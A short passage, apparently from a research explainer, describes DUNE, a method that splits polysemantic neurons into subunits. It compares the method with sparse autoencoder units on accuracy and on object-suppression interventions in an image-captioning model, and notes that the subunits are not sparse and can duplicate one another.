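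DUNE has the same accuracy as the original network by design, because the rest of the network still receives the original polysemantic neuron. This result shows that researchers can get clearer units without the accuracy loss that comes from replacing activations with an imperfect reconstruction, but it doesn't show that a network can work equally well with monosemantic neurons.

The subunits are also useful for interventions. When Bağcı and colleagues suppressed the subunits for an object in an image-captioning model, the captions still mentioned more of the other objects than after similar interventions on SAE units or the original neurons.

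DUNE does not constrain activations to be sparse, and its subunits are mostly non-zero and sometimes negative. It does make some connections sparser by assigning weights to particular subunits. Because it splits each neuron separately, several subunits can represent the same concept, and merging these duplicates would lose the exact match with the original network.
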